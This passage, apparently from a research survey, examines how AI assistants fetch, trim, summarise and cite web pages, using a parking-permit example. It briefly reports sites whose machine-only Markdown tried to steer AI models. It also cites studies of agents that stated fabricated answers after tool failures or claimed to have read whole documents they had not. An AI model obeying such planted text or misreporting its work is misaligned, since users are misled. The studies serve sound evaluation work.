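The most direct way to read content loaded by scripts is with a headless browser, which runs a page's scripts like an ordinary browser but without showing a window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers began with simple requests for HTML and switched to a headless browser when those requests failed on pages built by scripts.

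Using a browser takes more time and computing power. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) cites measurements in which starting the browser took about 13% of the total time, rendering the page 85% and extracting the data 2%. A five-second wait, as in *The Silent Spill*, is also long for someone who wants a quick answer. An assistant could save time and computing power by using the browser only when ordinary conversion returns almost no text, though this would miss pages whose HTML contains a placeholder, such as the old fee.

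Once the page is running, the software can convert the finished DOM to text as before. It can also read the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that browsers build for screen readers and other assistive tools. The tree lists elements by role and name, for example a heading called "Resident parking permits" or a closed panel called "Visitors". It omits most of the layout code and shows which panels are closed, so a model could decide to open one. However, the tree depends on the site's labels, and if a button has no name, neither the model nor a blind visitor using a screen reader can tell from the tree what it does.

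A third option is a screenshot, which a model that accepts images can read. A screenshot preserves table layouts and the text in pictures, and it shows what a visitor would see, including any consent notice that covers the page. But closed panels stay hidden, link addresses are lost, and a long page needs many images or one with very small text. Models also misread images. In *CLEAR*, a model working from the rendered page of a PDF misjudged an unlabelled chart that the converted text described correctly.

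### Rules against trained extractors

Extraction software has to decide which parts of the page are the main content, whether or not a browser has run the scripts. Foley compared 13 extraction tools on 1,497 pages of seven types. The main score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of extracted words that belong to the main content, with recall *R*, the share of the main content's words that the tool extracted:

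F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If 37% of a page were content, a tool that returned the whole page would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.54. The table shows four of the tools. Trafilatura uses handwritten rules, while Foley's own rs-trafilatura uses a trained classifier to identify the page type and then applies rules. MinerU-HTML and ReaderLM-v2 are small language models.

| Page type | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | ReaderLM-v2 |
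|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Documentation | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Service pages | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Forums | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Product grids | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Listings | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Single products | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Time per page | 44 ms | 1,570 ms | 97 ms | 10,410 ms |

Of the four tools tested, the two language models needed a powerful graphics processor, and the other two ran on an ordinary computer. All four did well on articles and much worse on shops and lists. Foley traces the failures to the structure of the pages. Some tools treat comments as clutter and so delete most of a forum thread. Product descriptions may be in JSON-LD, which many tools ignore. In product grids, filter panels are mixed in with the products.

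Foley developed rs-trafilatura using these same pages, which gave it an advantage. But it also led on 511 separate pages, scoring 0.90 against Trafilatura's 0.84, so its lead is probably real.

F1 is a poor guide to whether an assistant will get a particular fact right. If a page has 500 words of content and a tool loses only the fee, the score is still 0.999. The score also ignores word order, so scrambling a table doesn't lower it. Foley's second measure, the share of certain short phrases that appear in the output, is closer to what an assistant needs. The best tool, rs-trafilatura, kept 75.6% of the phrases. Trafilatura kept 69.5%, and Goose3, which removes the most clutter, kept only 49.5%.

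Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced MinerU-HTML in *Dripper* and trained it on about 986,000 pages labelled by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Software first divides a page into numbered blocks and shortens its code from about 44,600 tokens to 7,000 on average. MinerU-HTML then labels each block "main" or "other", and the software copies the main blocks from the original page. The model can therefore leave out the permit fee but can't change it. ReaderLM-v2 writes the Markdown itself, so it could in principle alter a figure. Liu and colleagues also note that it often repeats text or leaves stray tags behind.

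Liu and colleagues built their own benchmark of 7,809 pages, which people labelled by hand. Some of the results are very different from Foley's.

| Tool | F1 in Foley's test | F1 in Liu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Resiliparse (rules) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trafilatura (rules) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| magic-html (rules) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues count matching runs of five words instead of single words, so text in the wrong order lowers the score. They also sampled different pages. In each test, the developers' own tool beat the other tools that run locally. Large commercial models scored higher still when they did the labelling step, with 0.91 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.90 for GPT-5. On pages with tables, DeepSeek scored 0.91, MinerU-HTML 0.85 and Trafilatura 0.55, so trained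 models do seem to help most where rules work worst.

Other groups are trying to get this flexibility with less computation. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) trains ReaderLM-v2 to imitate handwritten rules for news sites. *PACE* learns separate extraction settings for each publisher from a few sample pages. *AICC* (2025) uses MinerU-HTML and adds a step that sorts the content into types such as headings, tables and code before writing the Markdown, so that each type can be formatted suitably.

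A trained extractor that takes one and a half seconds may be acceptable for an assistant that opens two or three pages per question, but a crawler that processes billions of pages would need a great deal of computing time to use it. No extractor can recover a fee that is missing from the code. Foley's benchmark contains few pages that depend on scripts, so its scores mostly measure how well extractors work when the content is already in the code.

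### Markdown for machines

Site owners can also make their pages easier to convert, most simply by putting the fee in the HTML that the server sends, as Search Engine World recommends. Some sites that normally rely on scripts send finished HTML only to bots, a practice called prerendering. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found it on 0.2–0.6% of sites, depending on which AI bot the researchers imitated.

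A site can also offer a Markdown version, which avoids menus and extraction errors. Under one scheme, the visiting program requests Markdown, and the server sends that version if it has one. Chen and colleagues tried this on 776 popular homepages, and only 12 (1.5%) returned Markdown. None of the fetch tools they could identify requested it, although Agent Ecosystem Testing lists the coding assistant Cursor as one that does.

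When Chen and colleagues served an identical file under five labels, OpenAI's tool read it when it was labelled HTML or plain text but rejected it when it was labelled Markdown, XML or CSV (a simple format for tables). In a separate test, the tool also rejected Word documents. It downloaded every file before rejecting it, so a council that published its fees as a CSV file would see a visit from ChatGPT in its log even though the model never read the figures. Anthropic's and xAI's tools read all eight formats in the test, including Word, which Anthropic's documentation does not list as supported.

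*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a new format for AI agents, called ATML. It responds to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that models can already read HTML well enough. The paper cites work in which versions of pages without layout code used 67.6% fewer tokens. That is weak support for a new format, since Tan and colleagues removed 94% of the tokens from ordinary pages without any help from the sites. Provenance and licensing are better arguments for ATML. HTML has no built-in way to record where content came from, and ATML would also state the terms on which an agent may use the content.

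Redesigning a whole site for agents can reduce the steps and tokens they need. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026), three models averaged 6.5 steps per task on a redesigned site and 9.3 on the original. On the redesigned site they also used 19–40% fewer input tokens, depending on the model. The savings came mostly from tasks that involved extracting and comparing information, and one task showed almost no change.

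Separate versions for machines create a new problem, because people rarely see them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found 19 sites whose Markdown addressed AI systems, mostly with harmless pointers to an index. Three of them tried to steer the model, including one where a company told assistants how to describe it. This comes close to the deliberate manipulation discussed later. Neglect could be a more common problem. If Harnwick updates the fee on its web page to £84 but forgets the Markdown version, residents who visit the site will see the right fee, but an assistant that reads the Markdown will still answer £60.

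## Cutting pages down to fit the model's context

Even after a page has been converted to text, it can be far longer than the answer requires. Harnwick's permit fee takes up one line in a document that may have thousands. Hua and Xiao (2026) estimate in *Semantics Delivery Network* that systems which fetch whole pages process 100 to 1,000 times as much content as their models use. Software therefore shortens the text before the model reads it, and sometimes removes the line with the answer.

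### How much fits

Anthropic charges nothing for a fetch beyond the tokens it adds, so longer pages cost more. They also take longer to read. OpenAI warns developers that lifting its usual cap on returned search text can raise both cost and delay. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. The table shows how many pages of the sizes Anthropic gives would fit in OpenAI's 128,000-token window for web search.

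| Document | Size | Anthropic's estimate in tokens | Copies that fit in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average web page | 10 kB | 2,500 | 51 |
| Large documentation page | 100 kB | 25,000 | 5 |
| Research paper in PDF | 500 kB | 125,000 | 1 |

The PDF leaves 3,000 tokens free. Anthropic's example of a single search used 6,039, so the context would not have room for both the PDF and a search of that size.

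This arithmetic is rough because the two companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so the same page can give two different totals. The error is probably modest for English. Anthropic's figures all assume four bytes per token, and *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (2026) found the same ratio using an OpenAI tokenizer on 2,688 files from code repositories. The PDF figure is the least reliable of the three because a PDF's size can include fonts and pictures as well as text.

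OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search context, but doesn't say how many tokens each setting allows. In tests by Agent Ecosystem Testing, the number of sources was 12 at all three settings.

### What long contexts do to accuracy

Larger context windows would not remove the need for cutting, because models make more mistakes with long texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents at context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also made up answers more often about things the documents didn't contain. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

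Researchers disagree about whether length alone reduces accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and accuracy still fell, though less for closed commercial models than for small open ones. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found nearly the opposite with five small open models. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed at 0.97 accuracy or higher up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those did so up to 32,000. When the researchers filled the same space with statements worded like the evidence, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a conflicting value for what the question asked about, and a single such statement multiplied the loss by between 9 and 110.

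Looking up one value is one of the easiest reading tasks, so length may matter more when the model has to reason about what it reads. Still, the finding fits the permit question well. Thirty pages of parking regulations might do little harm, while one sentence from the 2025 article, "a second permit costs £60", conflicts directly with the £84 figure. A method that only shortens the text can leave that sentence in.

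*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading open models on questions that can take dozens of searches. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered wrong answers they were unsure of, long before their windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. On one set of questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways, and prompting the model to keep searching lowered the share only to 57.8%.

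Hard questions lead to long searches, so some of this pattern would appear even if length did no harm, as with the low scores after a second search in Kale's study. Xia and colleagues partly answer this by showing that such endings were also common among the failures on questions that the models usually got right. When the software deleted all tool results except those from the latest three turns, GLM-4.7's average accuracy across three test sets rose from 51.8% to 59.9%. The model also made many more tool calls, which would make a user wait longer.

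### Cutting at a fixed length

Truncation, the crudest method, keeps the start of the text and drops the rest. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw* reports that a long tutorial broke off mid-word after 20,696 characters, although the tester had set no limit. Menus and other boilerplate came first and took up 97.5% of that text, leaving about 500 characters for the tutorial.

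The tester concluded that Anthropic applies an undocumented default limit. If so, it isn't a simple count of characters in the converted text, because a shorter page in the same tests came through at 25,925 characters. The software might measure the page's code before conversion. In another test, the tool seems to have stayed within a limit of 5,000 tokens, which is about 20,000 characters of English. It returned 17,186 characters, though the tester treats this as a large overshoot.

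Suppose Harnwick's permit PDF has 12 pages of about 3,000 characters each. A tool that cut it off at 20,696 characters would stop on page 7 and miss the rule about leased cars on page 9. The whole PDF is only about 9,000 tokens, 7% of OpenAI's search window, so the cut would save little room.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this kind of waste in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from system records. Its software cut tool results after 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. In the cut results, a list near the beginning reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but one near the end did so in only 4.7%.

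They then ran the agent with and without the cut. It found the fault in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the median number of tool calls was higher with the cut, at 68 compared with 53. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that a cut produces wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to get the information. A separate replay of a harder case supports this, though the sample is tiny: the agent succeeded in three of six runs without the cut and none of five with it. Their agent read system records, not web pages, but the same rule applies easily to both. Several pages may mention the £84 fee, but the condition on leased cars is only in the PDF, so a cut there is likely to lose it for good.

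Other software also cuts text by position. Of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined, one keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output, and another deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters.

### Keeping the passages most like the question

A more selective method splits the page into passages and keeps those that best match the question. One version in *LineRetriever* (2025) keeps up to ten passages of 100 tokens each. Neighbouring passages overlap by 10 tokens, so a phrase on a boundary may stay whole.

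To compare texts, an embedding model turns each into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, it is

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. But suppose a vector has only three, standing for permits, money and car ownership, and that the question "How much is a second permit?" becomes (2, 2, 0).

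| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "How much is a second permit? See our list of charges." | (3, 2, 0) | 0.98 |
| "Refunds for returned permits take 28 days." | (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| "Second: £84 from April 2026." | (1, 3, 0) | 0.89 |
| "Leased cars need a letter from the leasing company." | (1, 0, 3) | 0.22 |

For the first passage, the score is (2×3 + 2×2 + 0×0) / (√8 × √13), or about 0.98. The passage scores highest because it repeats the question, but it contains no answer. A tool that kept only the two highest-scoring passages would drop the one that gives the fee. Hua and Xiao describe the general problem as a mismatch between similarity and usefulness, and cite work in which passages very similar to the question misled models.

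Many systems therefore rank twice. *CORE* (2026) first picks 300 passages by similarity, then compares them with the query in finer detail and keeps up to ten, at most one from each document. This limit stops one long document from crowding out the rest, but it also means a single search can't return both the fee and the leasing rule if they are in different passages of the same PDF.

A passage cut from a page also loses the text around it. Without its heading, a reader can't tell what "Second: £84" is the price of or when it applies. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) attached the document's name, date and headings to each passage, which improved results by 21% on average over plain similarity search and reduced tool calls by about 44%.

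Despite these faults, passages seem to work better than documents cut to length. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 51.6% of questions correctly when one search method returned passages, and 47.6% when the same method returned cut documents. Passages are shorter, so the model could search more often before its context window filled. The advantage held for every search method except one, whose embedding model had been trained on much longer documents.

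Some coding assistants split web pages into passages. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that GitHub Copilot's fetch tool returns excerpts ranked by relevance, marks where it left text out, and occasionally puts the excerpts in the wrong order. Windsurf gives its model a numbered list of passages, and the model requests each one it wants. The model often read every passage when there were fewer than about 14, but only a few scattered ones when there were 50 or more.

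### Searching within the page

The model can also search the page for a word itself, using a tool such as OpenAI's find_in_page. How well this works depends on the tool. The research agent in *LongSearchEval* (2026) has a deliberately basic one that ignores capitalisation but otherwise finds only exact matches. A search for "leased" would find nothing in a PDF that says "lease cars" or "vehicles on contract hire", and a search for "lease" would find only the first phrase. The agent can also read the text in slices of 3,000 characters, and would reach the leasing rule on the ninth slice if it read that far.

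A string search that finds no match is weak evidence that a page lacks the information, but models don't always treat it that way. *Needle in the Web* (2025) reports that one open-source agent often used string matching to decide whether a page contained what it needed.

Searching has another drawback, which is that the model sees only the fragments it retrieves. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gave agents very long reports from a chemistry simulator, either pasted into the context up to a limit or saved to a searchable file. The agents produced the correct value about equally often either way, but they gave it as their answer less often when the report was in a file.

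### Filtering the page with code

Anthropic's newer tools let Claude write a short program that filters search results and fetched pages before they enter the context, a feature the company calls dynamic filtering. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests of two models with and without the feature on two benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for single facts that are hard to find, and DeepsearchQA asks for complete lists of answers, scored by F1.

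| Test | Model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic summarises this as an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% is in percentage points, and the average gain relative to the starting scores is about 25%. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, the cost fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus, partly because the output tokens used to write code also count. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its post gives no margins of error. Both test sets also consist of long, difficult searches with a lot of text to discard, so a simple question, such as one about a permit fee, would probably gain less.

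Filters fail when they fit the page badly. Suppose the council's charges have reached Claude's tool as a Markdown table, and Claude writes this:

```python
for line in page.splitlines():
    if "second" in line.lower() and "£" in line:
        print(line)
```

The program prints one line:

```
| Second | £60 | £84 |
```

The heading row shows that £60 was for 2025–26 and £84 is for 2026–27, but it has no pound sign, so it never reaches the model. Claude can run a second program to print the headings, but only if it detects that it needs them.

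Developers get filtering by choosing the newer version of the tool. Agent Ecosystem Testing describes filtering as off by default, while Anthropic describes it as on. Both can be right because the older version is still available. By June 2026, Anthropic had extended filtering to newer models, including Opus 4.8.

### Having another model read the page

Instead of writing a program, an assistant can pass the page to a second model, usually a smaller and cheaper one. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a lightweight model chooses which parts of a page to keep. This reduced costs by about 57% on long tasks with pages of 8,000 to 12,000 tokens.

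A model that only selects lines from a page can't misquote a figure, but it can drop lines it fails to recognise as important. *FocusAgent* (2025) has a smaller model keep the lines that look relevant to the task. The main model sometimes repeated the same clicks until it ran out of steps, because the trimmed page lacked the lines that would have shown that nothing was changing. In one chart-reading task, an agent with the full page succeeded in a single step on all four attempts, while the agent with the trimmed page used all 15 steps and never found the answer.

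Other systems have the second model write an intermediate summary. *VistaHop* (2026) publishes its instructions for this step. The summarising model receives the question and the first 30,000 characters of a page, and must cover the page's main points and anything that helps with the question in at most five sentences. Information can be lost when the page is cut or when it is summarised, and the main model can't tell which happened.

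The choice of summariser matters somewhat. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) found that an agent trained to summarise pages itself scored about 1.8 to 2.6 points higher than the same agent with a separate summariser. It also ran 28.5% faster than a set-up with a separate small model on the same amount of hardware. Part of the gain may come from the training rather than from having the agent write its own summaries.

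#### Claude Code's fetch tool

The best-documented intermediate summary is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The developer Mikhail Shilkov inspected the program as it ran and described its fetch tool in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (October 2025).

1. Claude, the main model, calls the tool with an address and a question about the page. The question is compulsory.
2. The software checks the address and fetches the page, or reuses a copy up to 15 minutes old.
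3. It converts the HTML to Markdown.
4. If the text is longer than 100 KB, about 25,000 tokens, it cuts the rest and adds a warning.
5. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and fast model, receives the text and the question. Its instructions are to answer concisely, from that text alone, and to quote no more than 125 characters at a time.
6. Claude receives Haiku's answer and a little information about the fetch, but never the page.

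If Claude uses Haiku to find the price of a second permit, Haiku might return "£84 a year from April 2026". That answer takes up about a dozen tokens instead of as many as 25,000, which leaves Claude's context free for its main work. But Claude receives only the answer, so it can't check the figure against the rest of the page. If Haiku takes the figure from the wrong column of the table, Claude receives £60 with no sign of the error.

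Shilkov guesses that Anthropic chose this design for reasons of cost, security and copyright, and accepts that the summary will sometimes leave out relevant details. In its September 2026 documentation, Anthropic also described the tool as "lossy by design" and explained that if Claude is told a page doesn't mention something, the reason may be that Claude didn't ask about it. Anthropic added that in earlier versions, if the small model was overloaded, its error message could reach Claude as though it were the content of the page.

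Anthropic's current documentation describes a partly different arrangement. When users sign in with a Claude account, Claude now hands the address and question to a subagent, a separate model instance with its own context. The subagent fetches and reads the page, then sends back an answer. By default it runs on whichever Haiku model Anthropic currently designates, or on the main conversation's model if Haiku isn't available. For other users, Claude still calls the fetch tool itself, and the model that handles background tasks reads the page. In both cases Claude doesn't see the full text of most pages. Users of the terminal version can press Ctrl+O to see what Claude asked and what came back.

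These details apply only to Claude Code. According to Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Methodology*, the fetch tool that Anthropic offers developers does not use a model to summarise pages before Claude reads them, so two Anthropic products can give Claude very different versions of the same page.

### Whether assistants notice the cut

Cutting a page does less harm if the text passed to the model is marked as incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that then reports them as "the records".

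Agents often don't notice that a web page has been cut. In tests by Agent Ecosystem Testing, Cursor's agents didn't report missing text because what they received looked complete. Windsurf's agents often said they had retrieved a whole document, then failed when asked to write it out. Claude noticed that something was missing from one page but blamed JavaScript instead of the length limit.

A model may also stop reading before it reaches the point where the page was cut off. *PaperAsk* (2025) gave assistants the web addresses of research papers and asked them to check claims against those papers. The checks failed 12–18% of the time in the assistants' web interfaces, compared with 1–3% when the researchers gave the models the full text through the developer interface. The assistants tended to read the abstract first and open the rest only if it seemed necessary. The two interfaces differ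 in other ways, so early stopping may not explain the whole gap.

Telling the model that text has been cut seems to help, especially if the notice suggests what to do next. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool results from coding agents, of which 518 carried a notice that the software had cut them. When the notice suggested a remedy, such as a narrower search, the agent's next step was a narrower query 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when it did not. Only 50 results had a notice without a suggestion, and the situations may have differed in other ways. Claude Code includes such advice when it returns only the first part of a long text file from the user's own computer, telling Claude how much it has sent and how to read the rest.

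An agent can notice a problem and still answer carelessly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools in 2,100 runs. Between 6% and 26% of the runs, depending on the agent, ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, usually because the agent accepted faulty data without question. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents were warned that a result was bad. Many mentioned the warning and became less confident, but still gave a number. When a short instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

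Both studies used data tools and other software, so the rates may not hold for web pages. But a permit assistant faces a similar choice when the text stops on page 7, and its instructions could allow it to tell the resident that it read only part of the document.

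## Summarising the pages and citing them

When the model starts to write, its context contains text from pages, snippets, or another model's summary of a page. The answer can depart from that text, and it can cite pages that don't support it. Researchers measure citation fidelity, which is whether the cited page contains what the citing sentence claims, and source suitability, which is whether the page is the right kind of source for the question.

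### How a summary departs from its pages

The table gives an invented example of each common departure, all about Harnwick's parking permits.

| Departure | What the pages contain | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | A second permit costs £84, and leased cars need a letter from the leasing company | "You can get a second permit for your leased car for £84." |
| Broader claim | The council expects to keep the fee at £84 until March 2027 | "The fee will stay at £84 until March 2027." |
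| Two pages merged | Harnwick charges £84, and a neighbouring town gives pensioners half price | "A second permit costs £84, or £42 for pensioners." |
| Old figure preferred | A 2025 article gives £60, and the council's page gives £84 from April 2026 | "A second permit costs £60." |
| Gap filled from memory | No page mentions delivery times | "Your permit should arrive within five working days." |

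Dropped conditions are hard to catch because everything left in the answer may be true. They also seem to be common. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. They had GPT-4.1 grade overviews on health questions against physicians' lists of points. The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy, and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. They scored only 21.6% for completeness. The physicians wrote their lists for chatbots, which give longer answers, so an overview of about 280 words was bound to miss some points.

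Overstated claims seem to be rarer. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of assistants' citations covered here, found that the assistant's sentence was more certain or more general than the cited page in 7.1% of the citations it scored.

A merged claim can look well sourced because each half comes from a real page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes an overview that put the end of the 2026 Oscars at around 10:30 p.m. Eastern time. The cited pages gave the date and time of the 2026 ceremony, but the only one with that end time was about the 2025 ceremony. The estimate was reasonable, and the researchers' checking software still accepted it as loosely supported.

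ChatGPT referred to Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death, according to The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds*. The answer alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT found old pages or answered from memory without searching.

When an assistant fills gaps in its sources from memory, the result can be harmful or harmless. A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the AI overview advised keeping the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues found that none of the cited pages gave this advice. In an example from Seo and colleagues, Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition system called YOLO but linked to a tutorial that didn't mention them, so readers couldn't use the link to confirm the description.

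Both studies that counted the two errors separately found more claims that were missing from the cited pages than claims that the pages contradicted. Xu and colleagues found 7.0% missing and 2.7% contradicted, and Seo and colleagues found 24.5% and 1.1%.

### When the pages disagree

Sometimes the pages give different answers. For *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as director, an AI Overview gave the year as 2024. Of the pages it cited, Netflix's gave 2024 and The Hollywood Reporter's gave 2023. Xu and colleagues found such a conflict behind 1.4% of the claims they checked. That figure probably understates how often search results disagree, because it misses any conflict involving a page that the overview didn't cite.

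To settle a conflict between pages, the model needs evidence of which page is newer and which publisher is responsible for the fact. In the permit example, "Second: £84" on the council's page should outweigh a sentence in a 2025 newspaper article. But the model may not receive the dates, because snippets often lack them and converting a page to text can delete the data block where many sites record them. Choosing the figure that appears on the most pages is unreliable, because several sites may repeat last year's fee while only the council publishes the new one.

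Conflicting figures badly misled the small open models in the tests described earlier, and also misled Gemini 3 Pro on US tariff revenue. An assistant could handle such cases better by giving both figures with their dates. A resident who reads "£84 from April 2026, although a 2025 article gives £60" can see why the figures differ.

### How journalists rated news answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated a BBC study on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

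The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 81% of answers had some problem if minor faults are included.

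Gemini raised the averages considerably. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the EBU reported a rate below 25% for each of the other assistants. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three must have averaged about 17% for significant sourcing problems and about 35% for significant problems of any kind.

In the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, 51% of the assistants' answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. That fell to 37% in the later study, ASIS International reports. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the study, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%. The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

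The 45% could include answers with correct facts but missing attributions, so it is not a rate of false answers. The EBU also looked at missing context and editorialising. The judges worked for news organisations, which have a stake in how assistants credit them, and the EBU used the results to press regulators to act. But the judges knew the news and their own coverage, so they could spot misleading summaries that an automated check against the cited page might miss.

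### How links get attached

Providers attach citations in different ways. Perplexity puts numbered markers in its answer and lists the addresses separately. OpenAI and xAI supply annotations, each with an address and a position in the answer. Google lists segments of the answer and the pages that go with each. Anthropic divides the answer into blocks of text and attaches citations to the blocks that draw on a source, as Anthropic's *Search results* explains.

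Here is a simplified answer with annotations. The numbers are character positions, counted from zero, and the end position is one past the last character.

```json
{
  "text": "A second permit costs £84 a year. Leased cars need a letter.",
  "annotations": [
    {"start": 0, "end": 33, "page": "council's permit page"},
    {"start": 34, "end": 60, "page": "council's permit page"}
  ]
}
```

The annotation on the leased-car sentence points to the wrong page, because only the PDF contains that rule. Software could confirm that the positions and the address are valid and still miss the mistake.

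The extract in Anthropic's citations makes an answer easier to check, but it may not support every detail. In Anthropic's example about Claude Shannon, the answer gives his date and place of birth. The extract breaks off after his full name, his dates and a list of his professions. It supports the date, but a reader would have to open the Wikipedia article to check that he was born in Petoskey.

A link doesn't prove that the assistant read the page. RESONEO found that ChatGPT cites many pages it hasn't opened. Agnoli and colleagues raise the possibility that Google's system writes an overview first and then looks for pages that match it, though their study can't test this.

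Few people check the sources that AI summaries cite. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reported on browsing data from 900 US adults. People clicked a link inside an AI Overview in 1% of cases, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes an early test of citations by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The excerpts were easy to trace, since Google returned the original article among its first three results. The tools often guessed when they should have declined,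 invented links, and cited copies of articles on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations. The results are not a guide to current error rates, because newer models have replaced products in the test, such as Grok-2, and few people use an assistant to identify an article from an excerpt.

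### *Verified Misguidance*

Seo and colleagues use the term "verified misguidance" for citations that lead to real pages but still mislead. They collected 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The subjects ranged from medicine and law to cooking and bicycles. The researchers chose subjects in which expertise matters and companies have something to sell, so good sources are probably harder to find for these questions than for typical ones.

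From 26 March to 9 April 2026, researchers sent the title of each question to ten models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. All the models used their providers' search tools and the same short instructions, which did not mention citations. The 112,000 answers contained 1,271,046 citations. The researchers then fetched the cited pages themselves. After they removed citations they couldn't evaluate, 761,495 remained.

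#### Three scores for each citation

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified every question, page and citing sentence. Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5 based on these labels, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

Intent–purpose alignment rates how well a page's purpose suits the kind of question. For example, a promotional page scores 1 as a source for a simple fact, and a reference page scores 5. Only 5.1% of citations failed.

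Source suitability depends on the page's subject and type of publisher. A personal blog or forum scores 1 on medical subjects, while an official body scores 5. On programming, a developer forum also scores 5 because programmers rely on such forums for tested solutions. The failure rate was 27.1%. For each subject, a panel of ten specialists rated the same combinations and largely agreed with the researchers' scores. But because each type has a fixed score, a careful doctor's blog scores the same as a careless doctor's blog.

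Answer–source fidelity compares the citing text with the page.

| Label | Score | Relation to the page | Share of citations | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | 4 | The claim is more certain or general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | 3 | The page contains the opposite | 1.1% | No |
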